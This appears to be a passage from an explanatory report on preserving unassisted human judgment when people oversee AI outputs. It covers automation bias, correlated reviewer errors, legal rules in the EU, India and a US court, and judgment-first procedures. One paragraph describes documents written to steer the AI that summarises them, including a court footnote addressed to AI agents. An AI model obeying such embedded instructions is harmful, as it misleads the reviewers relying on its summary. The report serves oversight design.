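# Keeping Unassisted Human Judgment in High-Stakes Oversight: Institutional Proposals and How They Work

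## What unassisted judgment protects against, and the five measures

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and overrules it where necessary. Courts, hospitals and regulators rely on this oversight for decisions they consider too consequential to leave to a machine. A reviewer is the person who makes or checks such a decision, for example a judge, official, clinician or referee. Reviewers now often use AI in their checking too. A reviewer's judgment is unassisted if they form it without seeing any AI output on the case or hearing about it from a colleague who has.

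Suppose an official must decide whether to let a depot for flammable chemicals open beside a river. An AI model has drafted the risk assessment, and the draft understates the chance of a flood because it relies on an old map. The official finds the draft convincing but, to be careful, pastes it back into the same model and asks it to find errors. The model suggests two wording changes and corrects a sum, but it doesn't correct the flood estimate. The official makes the changes and signs.

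The model drafted and checked the assessment and an official approved it, but the flood estimate rests on the model's judgment alone. Whatever led the model to rely on the old map while drafting will probably lead it to accept the map again while checking. The second pass caught a wrong sum, the kind of slip a model makes on one attempt and not on the next, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that the model makes every time. The official could have phoned the river authority, but had read the draft first and never formed a separate view of the flood risk that might have conflicted with it.

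Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, explains part of this. It can lead a reviewer to adopt a wrong output or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later ones. If the draft put the risk at one flood in 200 years, an official who doubted it might have moved it only to one in 150, when a current map would support one in 50. Errors are correlated when two reviewers or tools make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and a model that checks its own draft is close to the extreme case.

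Automation bias and anchoring occur within one person's reasoning, whereas correlation is a relationship between different reviewers' errors. Two conscientious reviewers who each argue with the AI, and often overrule it, can still miss the same flaw because both started from the same output.

### An experiment with pathologists

Experts are susceptible to these effects too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue were tumour cells. They judged the same images with and without AI. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

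Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same 20 again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The researchers used estimates from a working detection model rather than planting errors. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest, partly because it was trained on one collection of images and the experiment drew on three.

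The AI helped on average. Participants' mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. Across 560 judgments with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all the assisted judgments.

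So the average error shrank, but when people switched to the AI's side, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Both can happen because a model can move most estimates a few points closer to the truth while moving some to the wrong side of the threshold that determines the next step. An institution that evaluates its AI tool only by average error will miss these errors.

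The 7% rate is too low for the cases that matter for oversight, where the reader had been right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 judgments also include all those in which the AI was right and could mislead nobody. The rate may be too high in another respect, because no group judged the images twice without AI. Estimates of cell percentages by eye vary a good deal, so some participants would have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway, and the 7% includes those changes as automation bias whenever the AI was on the wrong side too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields, which is somewhat reassuring but does not replace the missing control group.

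The anchoring result comes from a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The participant's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, someone who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end near 29%, on the other side of the line. Under the countdown, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

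Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite treats a weight of about one half as sensible for good, independent advice, and finds that people usually give advice a weight of only about 30%. Worryingly, participants still moved toward the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own. They gave up correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but when they did so, their average error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without.

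More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and overall confidence rose once the AI was available. A reviewer's reported confidence is therefore little evidence that they thought independently.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

The usual response to a fallible reviewer is to add a second one. The second reviewer helps less the more often both make the same errors.

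Suppose an assessment contains an error. One reviewer misses it with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is p₁·p₂. If they are not, the covariance of the two misses comes on top. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p is √(p(1−p)). This gives:

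P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. When the reviewers are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of errors get past both of them. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

A reviewer with a 90% catch rate (the share of wrong AI-assisted decisions that a review detects) misses 100 of 1,000 flawed assessments. A second reviewer with the same catch rate catches 90 of those 100 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, 63 if their misses correlate at 0.3, and none if their misses coincide perfectly. The second reviewer scores 90% when tested alone in all three cases, so testing reviewers one at a time cannot show how much their misses overlap.

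By the same formula, a less accurate reviewer can be the better addition. A reviewer who works without AI and misses 30% of errors brings the joint miss rate down to 3% if those misses are fully independent of the first reviewer's. The rate is 3.7% with a colleague who misses only a third as many errors but shares the first reviewer's tool. However, people who trained at the same schools and read the same misleading file also tend to err together. If the unassisted reviewer's misses correlate with the first reviewer's at only 0.1, the joint rate rises to 4.4% and the advantage is gone. The 0.3 correlation in these examples is illustrative, and an institution would have to measure its own. It would also have to count false alarms, which the formula leaves out.

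### The duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for listed purposes in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires verification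 by two people.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it is the only one the Act names. They consider the duty badly placed because it binds the provider, while the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and assigns people to watch it. The provider has little control over organisational and motivational causes. A breach would also be hard to prove, since for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

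More important for the depot case, Article 14 also has no rule on whether overseers may use AI for oversight, and it does not mention errors that two overseers share. If the system that drafted the assessment were high-risk, the official who checked the draft with the same model would not have broken any prohibition in Article 14.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. Article 14 will now apply to high-risk systems for the listed purposes from 2 December 2027, and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities get no permanent exemption and have until 2 August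 2030 to comply, according to the amended wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Most of the standards meant to spell out the high-risk requirements are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. There is still time for the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier want.

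### Institutionalised distrust

A duty to enable awareness leaves much of the work to the individual overseer. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has instead proposed assuming that overseers can fail and designing their role accordingly. This approach is called institutionalised distrust, a term from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its rules are built on distrust of the people in office. Elections end their terms, and courts review their decisions.

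Laux expects overseers to fail in two ways. They may lack the competence to judge the system, a category that includes automation bias. Or their incentives may discourage careful oversight, as with a clerk who has too little time to form an independent view or an auditor who hopes the developer will hire the firm again.

The first of six principles, justification, requires an institution to give reasons for using an AI system and evidence, preferably from tests, that its form of oversight works. Periodical mandates rotate auditors so that they do not grow close to the companies they audit. Collective decisions involve several people, so that one person's bias or bad motive does not determine the outcome. Limited competence (legal power) of institutions keeps any single oversight body from gathering all the authority. It works best where other bodies have the technical skill to check that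 body. Justiciability and accountability let people appeal, complain or claim damages when oversight fails. Transparency covers how the oversight operates, whether the human involvement is real, and whether the overseers rely on AI themselves.

Laux presents these as design principles for public bodies, not as tested remedies. Some of them conflict with each other, since rotation removes auditors just as they become good at the job. Laux has more confidence in the principles to correct bad incentives than to make overseers more competent, because groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them.

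In the depot case, the justification principle would require the agency to insert flawed assessments into the official's workload and count how many the official caught. Transparency would require it to put on record that the same model did both the drafting and the checking. Collective decisions would require a second official, but this principle needs a supplement. Laux expects groups to benefit from members' different experience and ways of solving problems. If both officials consult the same model before they speak, much of that difference may be lost, and the more their errors correlate, the more often both will miss the same flaw.

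### The five measures

The five measures provide what the second official in that example lacks, or prevent its gradual loss. All of them take time, and those that remove AI from a live decision can also reduce accuracy. In the pathology experiment, the AI's help lowered average error by two to three percentage points.

- AI-free deliberation rests on an abstention rule, which forbids a reviewer to use AI for a stated task or stage, such as the meeting at which a panel weighs a case. It targets automation bias and anchoring by keeping the output away from people while they make up their minds.
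- In a judgment-first procedure, the reviewer records a judgment before the AI's output appears. The target is anchoring, since the first estimate is then the reviewer's own.
- An unassisted second review goes to another person, who has seen neither the AI's output nor the first reviewer's conclusion. It targets correlated errors between reviewers, and it needs arbitration, a step that settles the matter when the two disagree.
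- A diversity mandate requires that advice come from AI tools that differ in maker, model or method. This targets correlated errors between tools and leaves automation bias where it was: a reviewer may believe two tools that agree even more readily than one.
- Reversion drills are scheduled practice of the whole task with the AI off. They target the loss of skill through disuse, which the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, treats as a threat to every other form of oversight.

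## Writing a rule that keeps AI out of deliberation

An institution that wants to keep AI out of deliberation needs a written abstention rule, and first has to decide how much the rule will forbid. Rules meant to keep judgment human fall into four levels of strictness.

| Rule | What it forbids | What can still reach the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ban | AI may not decide; a person must approve every outcome | Draft decisions, recommendations, scores, summaries |
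| Recommendation ban | AI may not propose an outcome | Summaries, research, estimates of single facts |
| Deliberation ban | Nobody may use AI while the reviewers weigh the case | AI material that they read earlier or find in the file |
| Case ban | The institution may not use AI on the case at any stage | Only what outsiders, such as the parties, produced with AI |

A decision ban would have changed nothing at the riverside chemicals depot, because a person signed the assessment. A recommendation ban would have stopped the model from advising that the depot should open, but the model could still have supplied the flood estimate, which was the part it got wrong. A deliberation ban would have removed the model from the final check, but the official would have started that check with the draft's figure in mind. Only a case ban would have made someone at the agency work out the flood risk without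 the model.

These rules can't be ranked simply by strictness. A case ban includes the other three, but a deliberation ban alone doesn't ensure unassisted judgment. Panel members can leave every phone outside the door and obey the ban even if each of them read a model's recommendation the night before. A deliberation ban therefore also needs a provision on what goes into the file and when.

### The Indian draft regulations

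Rules that institutions present as protecting human judgment often only ban AI from making decisions. A detailed example is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft that the court's AI Committee published on 3 June 2026. Its first principle is "human primacy", under which AI must stay "strictly subservient" to human judgment and only judges may determine law, fact and justice. Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, accurately described the aim as prohibiting the use of AI to reach decisions, which is much narrower than keeping AI away from the judge.

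The main prohibitions are in regulation 20, which no authority may relax. A court may not reach an outcome through an algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. An AI system may not adjudicate or pass sentence "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop", meaning a person reviews the output and has the final say. Under regulation 20, a judge could therefore still use a tool that suggests a sentence, if the responsible authority approves it. The judge must treat the suggestion as advisory and evaluate it independently, but need not form a view before seeing it.

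Making an AI's role advisory does little to keep it from influencing people's judgment. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, participants were free to ignore the AI's estimate but still gave it a weight of 0.44.

On some questions the draft goes further, with rules that amount to recommendation bans. It bans risk scoring for any purpose, including flight risk, reoffending, bail and the credibility of witnesses. It also bans predicting how a party will behave or how a dispute will end. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, an analysis of the draft, contrasts these bans with practice in parts of the United States, where courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate the likelihood of reoffending.

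The draft prohibits any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations or the independence of the decision-making process. This provision is more likely about leaks and outside influence than about keeping AI out of deliberation, since the same draft requires a committee to develop and deploy AI tools "to assist in adjudication". If "independence" meant independence from the AI itself, judges would have to decide cases without using it.

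Plenty of assistance stays available. With prior written approval and an officer's supervision, courts may use AI for:

- legal research, finding precedents, checking citations and summarising documents;
- transcription and translation, which a person must verify;
- scheduling, case management and deciding which cases to hear first;
- speech, Braille and visual tools for people with disabilities.

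The list is illustrative, and the authority can approve other uses if it records its reasons. Officers must take "reasonable care" to verify what the AI produces, but Supreme Court Observer points out that the draft gives little guidance on this standard. The officer accountable for using the tool may also waive verification by recording reasons in writing, so the person relying on an output decides whether it needs checking.

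The draft sets a presumption in favour of adopting AI, and any restriction must come with written reasons and go no further than the concern behind it requires. A High Court could probably still ban AI from deliberation, because its AI committee may issue extra directions that are consistent with the national minimum standards, but it would have to explain what harm the ban prevents.

The same committees enforce the rule. Each consists of at least three judges and staff from a secretariat headed by an officer of district-judge rank. The secretariat receives reports of violations, and the committee inquires into them and orders remedies. The only remedy the draft names here is suspending the AI system, and it sets no penalty for a judge who misused one. A party harmed by a prohibited use applies to the court where it took place, which may mean complaining to the judge responsible.

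The published text is a draft, and the consultation on it closed on 15 July 2026 after an extension. If it is adopted, the Chief Justice of India will choose when it takes effect in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court will choose for the courts in that jurisdiction. They can set different dates for different provisions. Bakshi reports that the High Courts of Kerala and Gujarat have issued their own guidelines to district courts.

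### A ban on AI during argument

Nancy Rosenstengel, a US district judge in southern Illinois, issued a much shorter and stricter rule on 30 November 2026. Earlier that month she had heard argument in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, a workplace disability case. The plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, asked for a moment before answering a question, saying he was writing notes into a system that "pulls up my record for me". The judge agreed because accuracy mattered. Applewhite then typed on his phone before each answer and read largely from the screen, according to the order as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone Right in the Court*. He admitted, when asked, that this was AI. The judge told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

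Rosenstengel objected to Applewhite's reliance on AI in court, not to faster searching as such. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that Applewhite "was almost entirely dependent on it to address the court". The judge imposed no sanction, and Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

The new courtroom guideline nevertheless makes no exception for searching. Lawyers and self-represented litigants may "under no circumstances" use AI when presenting an argument or during trial. The hearing shows why a judge might prefer this rule. Applewhite first described a search tool, the judge accepted that explanation, and nobody could tell from the bench where retrieval ended and argument began. A rule that bans AI on particular occasions is easier to apply, because the judge only has to notice that someone is using AI,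 not work out what it contributed.

The rule reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026) is as strict as a ban on AI in deliberation, but it binds only the people addressing the court, so it is narrower than the article makes it sound. The judge may still use AI to prepare questions, and a clerk may use it when drafting the ruling. An institution could, however, apply the same kind of rule to its own reviewers.

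Illinois's state courts are less strict. The state's Supreme Court doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use but expects them to check AI-generated material before filing it, according to EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026). England and Wales, Australia and parts of Canada also generally ask lawyers to verify such material without requiring them to declare it, Supreme Court Observer notes. Such checks catch invented citations, but they don't keep anyone's judgment independent of AI, because a lawyer can verify every citation in an argument that a model wrote.

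### Defining AI when ordinary software contains it

All of these rules depend on the word "AI", which courts find hard to define. The US judiciary's effort to write national rules has stalled partly over the definition, and officials are moving towards shelving the effort, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

One approach is to define AI broadly and then make exceptions. In Lake County, Illinois, the Nineteenth Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courtroom C-204* (2025) covers any technology that simulates human intelligence, including anything that generates text, recommendations or predictions, but exempts spell-checking. A definition this broad also covers search boxes that autocomplete queries unless they are exempted, so what the rule prohibits depends mostly on its exceptions, and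 somebody has to keep them current.

The Indian draft, by contrast, excludes general-purpose software, but it brings back any that is "embedded with, augmented by, or functionally dependent upon" AI. Word processors and search engines increasingly fit that description, which undoes the exclusion. Supreme Court Observer finds the draft unclear on whether a lawyer who accepted a grammar suggestion must declare it when filing. It finds the draft unclear on translation and transcription software as well.

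Applewhite told the court that his tool worked offline and drew on a decade of case records, EconoTimes reports. A ban on "chatbots" or "online AI services" might have missed it.

A rule works better if it defines the forbidden tool by what the tool does with the case. Such a rule forbids software that composes an answer, estimate or recommendation about the case, wherever it runs, but allows software that displays a document or finds pages containing a phrase the reviewer typed. Search engines are hard to classify because the same page may show a written answer above a list of links. The software also ranks the links by its estimate of what matters, so a reviewer who reads only the top three has let it choose the evidence.

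A rule that covers only deliberation can avoid much of the difficulty by controlling the equipment. The panel meets with paper files, or with laptops on which the institution has installed a short list of programs, so members don't have to decide for themselves whether each feature is allowed. Somebody must still maintain the laptops, because an update can add a writing assistant to a permitted program.

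### Staff, files, access and emergencies

**Clerks and advisers.** A judge who never opens an AI tool may still work from a clerk's memo that a model largely wrote. The memo presents the model's view of the case under a trusted colleague's name, so the judge has less reason to doubt it. The rule has to bind everyone who briefs a reviewer on the case, including interns and outside experts. It must also forbid them to pass on a model's conclusions, even in informal conversation.

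**Submissions and summaries.** No court can keep out all AI-written argument when the parties write with AI. The Indian draft would require them to certify such use when they file. That helps only a little, because a reviewer already knows that a submission is one-sided, and the opponent will usually answer it. A summary made inside the institution needs stricter treatment because it looks neutral and nobody has the job of challenging it. If an AI summary of the depot file left out the date of the flood map, the official would have no reason to look for it. The safest course is to remove internal AI summaries before reviewers open the file and give them the original documents instead.

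Authors can also write for the model that will summarise their document. A footnote in Rosenstengel's opinion addresses "any AI agent reading this order". The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduced it in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026) and thought it unclear whether such a note would affect any AI program. A party could do the same thing less openly to try to bias the summary that a clerk requests.

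**Translation and disability access.** Taken literally, "under no circumstances" forbids automatic captions for a deaf lawyer. A rule for reviewers should permit tools that change the form of material, such as text-to-speech or Braille conversion, at every stage, or it will exclude some people from the work. Translation is harder to exempt because the choice between "threatened" and "warned" in an asylum interview can decide the claim. The Indian draft requires a person to verify the translation against the original, and a deliberation ban can require this check before the panel meets. Tools that describe images for blind users are also hard to exempt because a description of a photograph in evidence is an AI output about the case. Having a person describe the image avoids this problem. If no one is available, the reviewer should be allowed to use the tool, and the record should note that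 they relied on it.

**Emergencies.** A panel that deliberates without AI can carry on if the AI breaks down. The Indian draft requires High Courts to keep a manual fallback for failures and test it periodically, and a ban on AI in deliberation already provides part of that fallback. Urgent cases make the ban harder to follow. Supreme Court Observer notes that lawyers often prepare petitions against unlawful detention within hours, and a panel facing one at night will want to use AI to save time.

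An exemption for urgent cases would remove the protection when reviewers may need it most. Participants in the pathology experiment relied more on the AI when a countdown was running. Some emergencies will still justify an exemption, but only someone outside the panel should be able to grant it, and they should give reasons and set an end date. A person who has seen no AI output should re-examine the panel's decision soon afterwards. The Indian waiver of verification is a poor model because it lets the person who wants the shortcut approve it.

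### Evidence for keeping AI out of the room

The closest evidence is the pathology experiment, which gives a fairly good reason to withhold AI output until reviewers have formed a view. But it tested individuals rather than panels, and its AI displayed only a number, with no argument, so it cannot show how far a chatbot that argues for one side would sway a panel. Officials may be harder to persuade because they can check claims against a file, they hear the other side, and they must give reasons.

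The case for withholding AI throughout deliberation is weaker, and rests more on the risk that several members will adopt the same error. Independent errors by five members partly cancel in the average, but a tool that moves all five a point in the same direction moves the average by the full point. Excluding AI can also lead to a worse decision, because a model that is right would improve the panel's judgment.

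### A model clause and its loopholes

The clause below is for a panel that decides licences, appeals or similar cases. It applies from when members receive the file, because anchoring can begin with the first page they read.

1. From receiving the file until they sign the decision and its reasons, panel members may not use an AI tool on the case. The same applies to anyone who advises them on it, and nobody may tell them what such a tool produced.
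2. An AI tool is software that composes text, estimates, rankings or recommendations about the content of a case, online or offline. Spell-checkers and searches for exact words are not AI tools.
3. Before the panel receives the file, the registry removes any summary, draft or recommendation that the institution made with AI. The parties' submissions stay in.
4. Members may use tools that convert speech, text or Braille for access, and translations that a qualified person has checked against the original. The registry records both.
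5. The head of the institution, who may not sit on the panel, can suspend this rule for one urgent case, in writing. A person who has seen no AI output on that case reviews the decision within 14 days.

The phrase "on the case" leaves the widest gap. A member can ask a model how often rivers of a certain size flood, without mentioning the depot, and the answer can still anchor their estimate of the depot's flood risk. Deleting the phrase would close the gap but also bar members from using AI in any of their other work while any file was open, which few institutions would accept.

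Staff may also use AI to choose which documents go into the panel's file. Every page would be an original, but the panel would see only the originals a model had selected. A search log would let someone examine the selection later.

The parties' experts present a similar problem, since an engineer may testify in person to a flood estimate that came from a model. The panel can ask how the engineer reached the estimate. If both sides' engineers consulted the same model, their agreement will look like independent confirmation, and the clause doesn't require either of them to mention the model.

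## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output

A panel that bars AI until it has signed its decision must decide without information the AI might have provided, such as that someone had moved the river gauge near the chemicals depot. A judgment-first procedure gives up less, because the reviewer sees the AI's output after recording a view and may then change that view. For the same reason, it protects the final decision from the AI's influence less fully than a ban does.

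### The lock-and-reveal procedure

1. The reviewer reads the raw case. For the official in the depot case, that means site plans, river records and inspection reports, with no AI summary or score among them that could anchor the first entry.
2. The reviewer records a judgment, with reasons and a level of confidence. The official might write: "About one flood in 50 years, because recent gauge readings are higher than the map allows for. I am 80% sure it is worse than one in 100." An entry that read "some flood risk" would fit almost any AI output, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the official had changed their mind.
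3. The software locks the entry, which means that it stamps the time and refuses later edits. People who have just read a persuasive answer can easily believe that they thought so all along. Without a lock, they can adjust the first entry to match, honestly or not.
4. The software reveals the AI's output. The AI must have worked from the same raw case without seeing the reviewer's entry, or its agreement means little.
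5. The reviewer keeps or revises the judgment and gives a reason that points to something in the case. "The gauge moved upstream in 2015" is a reason, but "the model disagrees" is not. When reviewer and AI disagree, the form should demand a reason for keeping the first view as well as for changing it. If only a change needs explaining, keeping the first view is less work.
6. The institution stores both versions and the AI's output. With the final version alone, it couldn't tell a reviewer who agreed with the AI from one who gave in to it.

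### What the two records measure

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases this way and later learns the right answers. The reviewers' first entries were wrong in 150 cases and the AI was wrong in 100. In 30 cases both were wrong.

| First entry | AI's output | Cases | Reviewer switches to the AI's answer | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 780 | – | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 28 | 28 |
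| Wrong | Right | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | – | 30 |

The final decisions contain 106 errors. The agency could count them without the first entries, but it needs those entries to see how the errors arose. The entries show that reviewers switched in 60% of the cases where switching would help and in 40% of those where it would do harm, and that they stopped 42 of the AI's 100 errors.

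These reviewers would have made 100 errors instead of 106 if they had always deferred to the AI, but they would have stopped none of the AI's errors. If they had never deferred, they would have stopped 70 of the AI's errors but made 150 errors in total. An agency has to decide whether it cares more about reducing total errors or stopping the AI's errors, and that depends on whether the AI's errors do more damage than the reviewers' own.

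The first entries also supply the correlation that an institution otherwise has to guess when it estimates how often two reviewers err together. Here the reviewers and the AI would both be wrong in 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and they were both wrong in 3%. Rearranging the formula for joint misses gives:

ρ = (0.03 − 0.015) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.14

For numerical judgments, the records show how much weight a reviewer gave the AI:

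weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An official who first estimates a 2% yearly chance of flooding, then sees the AI's 0.5% and settles on 1.4%, has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4. The confidence levels can also be checked, since entries marked "80% sure" should prove right about 80% of the time.

Most of these measures require the right answers, which may come from later events, an expert panel or test cases that the agency plants. For decisions that never get a right answer, the agency can still count how often reviewers switch, but it can't tell good switches from bad ones. Figures for one reviewer are also imprecise. Someone who switched in 12 of 20 disagreements might have an underlying rate between about 36% and 81%, so it makes sense to pool reviewers' results before drawing conclusions.

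### The Mayfield fingerprint

Forensic science adopted a similar procedure after a mistake in 2004, when the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings. JURIST's *FBI Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports this as "sloppy work". The FBI had run a fingerprint from the Spanish investigation through IAFIS, its automated fingerprint database, which returned 20 candidates. Mayfield's print was fourth, according to Free Press, and an examiner declared it a match.

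*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2006) established that the examiner knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from, so prior suspicion of Mayfield did not cause the error. The error arose in the comparison itself. A latent print, the kind a person leaves on an object, is often faint or partial. After finding ten points of unusual similarity, the FBI's examiners began to work backwards from Mayfield's clear print, looking for its features in the unclear latent print and reading ambiguous marks as matches. The FBI withdrew the identification after examining another man's prints. A follow-up report by the Inspector General recounted that Mayfield had by then spent 14 days in custody and that the bureau apologised.

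To prevent such circular reasoning, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a latent print before comparing it with a candidate's print. The FBI's revised procedure requires this, according to slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. Examiners must separately document any features they later rely on that differ from their first analysis. A supervisor can therefore see which features an examiner found in the latent print alone and which they found only after seeing the candidate's print. Forensic scientists use the term sequential unmasking for interpreting the trace before seeing the reference material.

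The FBI also changed its training and introduced blind verification, in which a second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. We therefore can't tell from its later performance how much the documentation rule achieved by itself.

The rule also does not remove a danger that comes from the search. A database as large as IAFIS can produce a "confusingly similar" print from the wrong person, according to the 2006 report, as quoted by Forensic Resources. The ranking can also mislead examiners. In 2012, Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies forensic experts, and his colleagues tested this by placing computer-ranked lists in the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varying the position of the true match. False identifications were more common near the top of a list, and some examiners made them even though the true match was further down. A laboratory could shuffle the candidates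 and hide their scores, but examiners would then have to give the twentieth candidate as much attention as the first.

### Cognitive forcing functions

Recording a judgment first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think when making a decision. Doctors use others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on AI advice. The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient three times out of four, offered suggestions with explanations. In some rounds participants saw these immediately. In others they had to either decide before seeing them, wait 30 seconds for them, or click a button to request them.

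When the AI was wrong, participants without AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. Those who saw its suggestions immediately were right 8% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random from the list. Those with a forcing function were right 27% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Across all the questions, though, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points, from roughly 72% to 67%, on the questions the AI got right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends again on which errors are worse.

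The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no evidence that deciding first protects people better than a 30-second wait. Deciding first has the practical advantage of leaving a record of the person's unassisted judgment.

Participants who enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success rate on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an institution shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which one they prefer. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a view that professionals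 may tolerate the extra effort better than consumers do.

### The veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when professionals see an AI's conclusions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own conclusions first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

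Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings among radiologists who saw its output from the start, and on 89% among those who decided first. The gap looks small partly because most dogs have few of the 33 findings, and everyone agrees about most of the absent ones. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%, which let the researchers separate the flag's effect from that of the evidence in the image. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the group that decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a jump of 15. Both groups looked at the same X-rays, so the 13-point difference is a fair estimate of what the flag added. Anchoring almost disappeared for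 findings that need immediate treatment, with radiologists reporting 67% of flagged ones in the first group and 65% in the second.

On findings where experts rarely disagree, deciding first slightly raised accuracy when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly lowered it when the AI was right (94% against 96%). With 19 participants, differences this small are only suggestive, but they are in the same direction as the meal experiment's results.

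Deciding first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But it felt slower. Radiologists who decided first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while the others rated it 4.2. Those who decided first also found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. An institution that introduces the procedure should expect complaints about delay even if the work takes no longer.

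### The trial with 70 clinicians

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 the researchers had set up for diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then consulted the AI and revised. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

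Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. Those who answered first with conventional resources scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's output. The trial used both sets of answers from this second group and reported the first as its result for conventional resources.

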